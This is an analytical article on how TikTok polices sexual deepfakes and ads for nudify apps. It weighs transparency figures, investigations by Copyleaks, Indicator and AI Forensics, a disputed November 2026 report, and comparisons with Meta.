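None of these figures separately counts sexual deepfakes, StopNCII matches or requests that TikTok met within 48 hours. The closest is a breakdown of removed videos by policy for the last quarter of 2025. According to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*, "Edited media and AI-generated content" made up 1.8 per cent of removed videos, sensitive and mature themes 21.2 per cent, and safety and civility 9.1 per cent. A sexual deepfake could plausibly belong in any of the three. The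 AI category must also include many non-sexual videos, such as political fakes.

TikTok counts the 24 hours from when a video is posted, but the Act's deadline runs from the victim's request, so the 24-hour figure also doesn't measure compliance with the Act. If a fake stays up for a month and TikTok removes it two hours after a valid request, TikTok has met the deadline even though the video counts against its 24-hour rate. The removal rules were also in force for only the last six weeks of the quarter.

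TikTok has some legal basis for giving less detail in the United States. California's law required platforms to disclose how they handle particular categories of content, but TikTok omitted those disclosures from its April filing because a federal appeals court had found the provisions unconstitutional. It gives more detail elsewhere. Social Media Today reported that TikTok published its sixth report under the EU's Digital Services Act in early 2026, along with more detailed category breakdowns for July to September 2025.

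More detailed removal counts would still not show how much TikTok missed. Suppose people upload 1,000 sexual deepfakes in a month. TikTok's software finds 600, users report three more, and TikTok removes all 603. TikTok could truthfully announce that it had removed 99.5 per cent of those 603 before any report, even though 397 others remained on the app. The percentage would be the same if people had uploaded only those 603, because it is based only on the videos TikTok removed.

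User reports do not reveal everything that TikTok's detection misses, because a fake of a private person may reach only a few dozen viewers, none of whom tells her or TikTok. A rise in removals could mean better detection or more abuse. To estimate what it misses, TikTok would need to have moderators review a random sample of the videos people watch, then publish how many contained intimate images. Sexual deepfakes are probably rare among billions of videos, so the sample would have to be very large or focus on the searches and accounts where they are most likely to appear.

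## What investigations of nudify advertising found

Outside investigators have looked for TikTok's mistakes mainly in its advertising. They can collect ads without handling a victim's picture. TikTok also has less excuse for a bad ad than for a bad post, because it reviews ads before they run and earns money from them. TikTok removed ads that journalists found in 2025 and early 2026, but in November 2026 it responded to a newer report by disputing that the examples were ads.

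The number of nudify ads does not measure the number of sexual deepfakes. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a six-month study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, treats the creation of deepfakes separately from their dissemination. Nudify ads belong to the creation stage because they bring customers to an app. A customer may then post the result on TikTok, send it to a group chat or keep it.

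### Ads for "kissing" apps

In 2025, a press investigation counted about 1,000 TikTok ads, all shown in Europe, for apps that turn photos of two people into a video of them kissing. The story seems to have started with Forbes. In *Disturbing A.I. Apps Allow People to "Kiss Anyone They Want"*, the US campaign group NCOSE credits a Forbes article with observing that these apps were "taking deepfakes mainstream", and describes social media as "flooded" with ads for them.

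TikTok removed the ads because of the lack of consent. Meta said similar ads on its platforms broke no rule. A fake kissing video would rarely count as an intimate image under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because a kiss is neither nudity nor a sexual act. NCOSE calls such a video "a grave violation of sexual boundaries" because the person in it has to live with knowing that others saw it and may believe it, though many people would consider it harmless. TikTok's decision was closer to NCOSE's view than Meta's was.

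The decision also came after the ads had already run. A reviewer could tell without installing the app that promising a kiss with anyone the customer wants raises a consent problem.

The count covers only Europe, probably because the data came from the ad library TikTok built to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable record of each ad while it runs and for a year afterwards. TikTok does not give outsiders an equivalent record of American ads. The European record also has a large gap, because when a platform removes an ad for breaking its rules, it must delete the ad's content and the advertiser's name from the library and leave only the reason for removal. Researchers who search the library after TikTok removes ads will therefore find less than those who searched before.

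### Ads for deepfake apps, December 2025 to March 2026

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-generated material, found more than 50 sexually suggestive TikTok ads for deepfake apps between December 2025 and February 2026, with tens of thousands of views. If that is a combined total, the ads averaged at most about 2,000 views each. That is a small audience for TikTok, but even one viewer who uses an advertised app can make a fake of someone.

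O'Reilly's April 2026 article for Business Insider is valuable because it adds to Copyleaks' findings. Business Insider saw more than a dozen such ads itself in March, after the period Copyleaks had covered, and TikTok removed the ones it was sent. This is good evidence that TikTok's review had let through ads the company was unwilling to defend.

These ads should have been relatively easy to catch, because TikTok forbids suggestive ads as well as ads for nudify services. A reviewer could have rejected a sexually suggestive ad without knowing what the app did.

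Copyleaks has a commercial interest in these findings because it makes an AI detector and benefits when people believe that platforms cannot moderate without help. Its research page, *Insights & Analysis*, lists the TikTok report alongside a comparison of its detector with a competitor's and an item that refers to an "urgent need" for large-scale AI detection. This is a reason to check its claims, and Business Insider partly checked those about the winter ads.

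The same page describes "the rise of ads for sexualized deepfake apps", but fifty ads from one winter cannot establish a rise. Copyleaks would also need results from an earlier period, gathered with the same method and effort. Its sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users see such ads. Ad systems also tend to show people more of what they have already watched, so an investigator who lingers on one nudify ad may soon see many more.

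Copyleaks' technical expertise is more useful for investigating some TikTok ads than others. *Deepfake scams using Taylor Swift and Rihanna flood TikTok, report warns* (Bîzgă, 2026) described another Copyleaks investigation, into scam ads built on AI fakes of celebrities. A detector could help expose those ads because the deception was in the video. To investigate a nudify ad, someone needs to know what the app does and whether anybody paid TikTok to show the clip, and software that recognises AI images cannot establish either.

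### Why 9.5 million removals do not give a failure rate

TikTok says it removed 9.5 million ads between July and September 2025. The ratio of Copyleaks' 50 ads to that total, about one to 190,000, does not show how well TikTok enforces its ad rules.

The two figures cover periods that do not overlap. The 9.5 million figure includes ads that broke any of TikTok's advertising rules, most of which have nothing to do with sex, while the 50 ads are only those Copyleaks happened to find. Calculating a failure rate for nudify ads requires knowing how many advertisers submitted and how many TikTok allowed to run, and neither number is public.

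In each of two hypothetical cases, 200 nudify ads run on TikTok in three months and investigators find 50 of them.

| | Many attempts | Few attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nudify ads that advertisers submit | 10,000 | 400 |
| Ads that TikTok stops before they run | 9,800 | 200 |
| Ads that run | 200 | 200 |
| Ads that investigators find | 50 | 50 |
| Share that TikTok misses | 2% | 50% |

An outsider would see the same 50 ads whether TikTok's review was very good, as in one case, or no better than a coin flip, as in the other. The total of 9.5 million would not help to distinguish the two cases, because even 9,800 nudify ads would be only about 0.1 per cent of it.

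It would also matter when TikTok removed each ad. A single total for "removed" ads can hide the difference between an ad that reviewers rejected before anyone saw it, which is a success, and one they took down after 30,000 views, which is at least partly a failure.

Researchers can get closer to a real rate by submitting test ads themselves, because they then know how many they sent. A watchdog did something similar with political ads before the 2024 US election. Ortutay (2024) reports in *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* that TikTok told the Associated Press it had wrongly approved four of the ads "during the first stage of moderation" but that none had run. This method can't test later checks if researchers withdraw their ads before publication, as they ethically should.

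A similar test of nudify ads could use pictures of an invented person and a website with no working tool, so nobody would be at risk. It would still measure only how TikTok handles the kinds of ads the researchers thought to write.

### The November 2026 dispute

On 4 November 2026, the New York Post published findings from Copyleaks about nearly 50 apps that can make sexual deepfakes. According to CaraComp's *TikTok's Response to Nearly 50 Deepfake Apps on Social Media* (2026), the apps' makers promoted them mainly through TikTok ads. The ads were typically sexual and showed what the apps could produce, and some led to websites with ready-made options for undressing people. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so it is not a neutral source.

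The new figure counts apps, each of which could have had one ad or hundreds, so it isn't directly comparable to the 50 or so ads from the previous winter.

TikTok replied that it could not find the ads running. CaraComp, citing the Spanish outlet NeoTeo, reports that TikTok also said the examples it had seen looked like user-uploaded videos and a profile page. Qué!'s *Deepfakes sexuales TikTok* (2026), published three days after the Post's story, also reported that TikTok had not found the ads.

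Copyleaks and TikTok could both be telling the truth. Apple removed three of the apps from its App Store on 29 July, more than three months before the Post's story. If Copyleaks collected its examples around then, the ads may have stopped running by November, in which case a search for active ads would have found nothing.

Ads and posts also overlap on TikTok. The company sells Spark Ads, in which a business pays to show an existing post to more people. The same video can appear as an ad in one person's feed and as an ordinary post on the account's profile. Someone with only a link to the video would see the post.

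App makers can also promote a product without buying an ad from TikTok by paying people to praise it. The news outlet Indicator identified dozens of accounts, most fronted by young women, that recommended AI study apps on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing that they were paid to do so. One account had posted more than 100 variations of the same advice. Most viewers would call such a video an ad if they knew about the payment, but TikTok would have no record of an ad sale.

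Promoters of nudify services used ordinary-looking posts well before this dispute. An older NewsNation report, *AI-generated TikToks, YouTube videos push websites that turn photos into AI nudes*, described TikTok videos with nearly identical scripts and the same robotic voice, all apparently made with AI. Within about a day, TikTok blocked a search that led to them, but related searches still brought them up. This makes TikTok's explanation in November believable, but it also means the company had a different kind of moderation problem.

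Other research does not resolve the disagreement between Copyleaks and TikTok. *Don't Look at This Photograph*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, lists TikTok among at least nine platforms where it found accounts and content that "promoted or ran ads for" websites offering NCII. That wording is consistent with both versions.

Whether the videos were ads or unpaid posts matters for judging TikTok, though it makes no difference to a woman whose photo ends up in one of the apps. If they were ads, TikTok reviewed them, accepted money for them and broke its own ban on advertising nudify services. If they were unpaid posts, its software failed to recognise promotion of image-based sexual abuse, which is a less embarrassing mistake but affects a much larger part of the app.

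TikTok's reply also covered only the examples the company had seen, which may have been a small part of the evidence on nearly 50 apps. In the reply as reported, TikTok did not deny that the videos and the profile promoted deepfake apps.

Some of these apps plausibly advertised on TikTok, since TikTok took down similar ads in the spring. Copyleaks' larger claim, that TikTok ads were the main way of promoting them, is harder to accept without more evidence. Copyleaks would have had to search other platforms just as thoroughly to show this, and other investigators have found thousands of nudify ads on Meta's platforms.

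### Records that would settle it

Copyleaks could settle much of this by publishing a screen recording of each example that shows TikTok's paid-ad label, along with the date, country, account name and video ID. A cropped screenshot would not be enough, because it would look the same whether or not anyone had paid to promote the video.

TikTok has better records. It could use each video's number to check whether any advertiser had ever paid to promote it, including through Spark Ads, not only whether an ad was running in November. If one had, TikTok's review records should show who or what approved the ad, and when. If none had, TikTok could say so for every example, and Copyleaks would have to withdraw the word "ads" or produce recordings that contradict TikTok.

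Any of the ads that ran in Europe in the summer should still have an entry in TikTok's library, even if TikTok has since removed the content. Checking the library requires no cooperation from either company, but if the ads ran only in the United States, there may be no public trace of them.

Undisclosed payments would be the hardest to rule out. TikTok might not know if an app's developer paid an account owner directly, so even an honest search of its advertising records could miss a paid campaign.

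### How Meta compares

Researchers have studied Meta's nudify ads far more thoroughly than TikTok's. Indicator had already identified more than 10,000 such ads on Meta's platforms by June 2025, when Meta announced new technology to detect them. Working with the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies online deception, Indicator then found thousands more, which it described in *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers*. *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* put the total for 2025 at more than 25,000. These counts show that the ads continued after Meta's announcement. No comparable series of counts appears to exist for TikTok.

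In its 2026 audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, Indicator counted at least 11,336 ads since February for websites that promise to undress people in photos and put them in explicit videos. Meta eventually removed 85.7 per cent of the ads and took no action on 1,616. The ads reached millions of users, and Meta removed many of them only after people had seen them.

Indicator's count is more than 200 times the number of ads that Copyleaks found on TikTok over the winter. That ratio is not a reliable comparison of the two companies' problems, because Indicator covered a longer period and had experience with the advertisers, many of whom were repeat offenders. Meta's ad library also lets people search ads from around the world and see how many people an ad reached in the EU and the UK. Someone looking for the same ads on TikTok in the United States has to wait for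 them to appear in a feed.

Even two counts of ads on the same platform can differ greatly. In *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports that the research group AI Forensics identified more than 84,000 Meta ads since January 2026 that fitted the pattern of one network of related apps. That is over seven times Indicator's figure for a largely overlapping period. Indicator counted ads for websites that offered to undress people, whereas AI Forensics matched ads by their text and other features, which could include ads that never mentioned sex. If the choice of method can change the total sevenfold on one platform, comparisons between platforms with different ad libraries are very uncertain.

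The removal rates are not comparable either. TikTok removed all the ads that Business Insider sent it, but a platform has a strong incentive to act when a national news outlet contacts it. Meta's 85.7 per cent covers thousands of ads, including many that journalists may not have reported to it. Both figures exclude ads that the companies rejected before publication and ads that nobody outside the companies found.

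Some of the advertised services may not work. Indicator found that some Meta ads led to sites that never delivered the promised nudes, which suggests that scammers were imitating nudify services. Ad counts therefore somewhat overstate the number of working tools. Even when the tool is fake, the platform has carried an ad offering to undress someone, and the customer may have given a stranger's photo to a scammer.

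The AI Forensics study is also relevant to TikTok because it shows how the apps avoided scrutiny. One app offered hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it directly from the app store, but could show people who came through a Meta ad a different interface for making sexual images. Apple removed 19 apps and told Wired that, after it approved the apps, the developers had changed the web content they loaded. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 linked advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

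These findings concern ads on Meta, and it is not clear how many of the same developers used TikTok. But the trick would work against any reviewer who looks only at the ad and the app-store page. To catch it, TikTok would have to open the app through the ad and check it again after approval.
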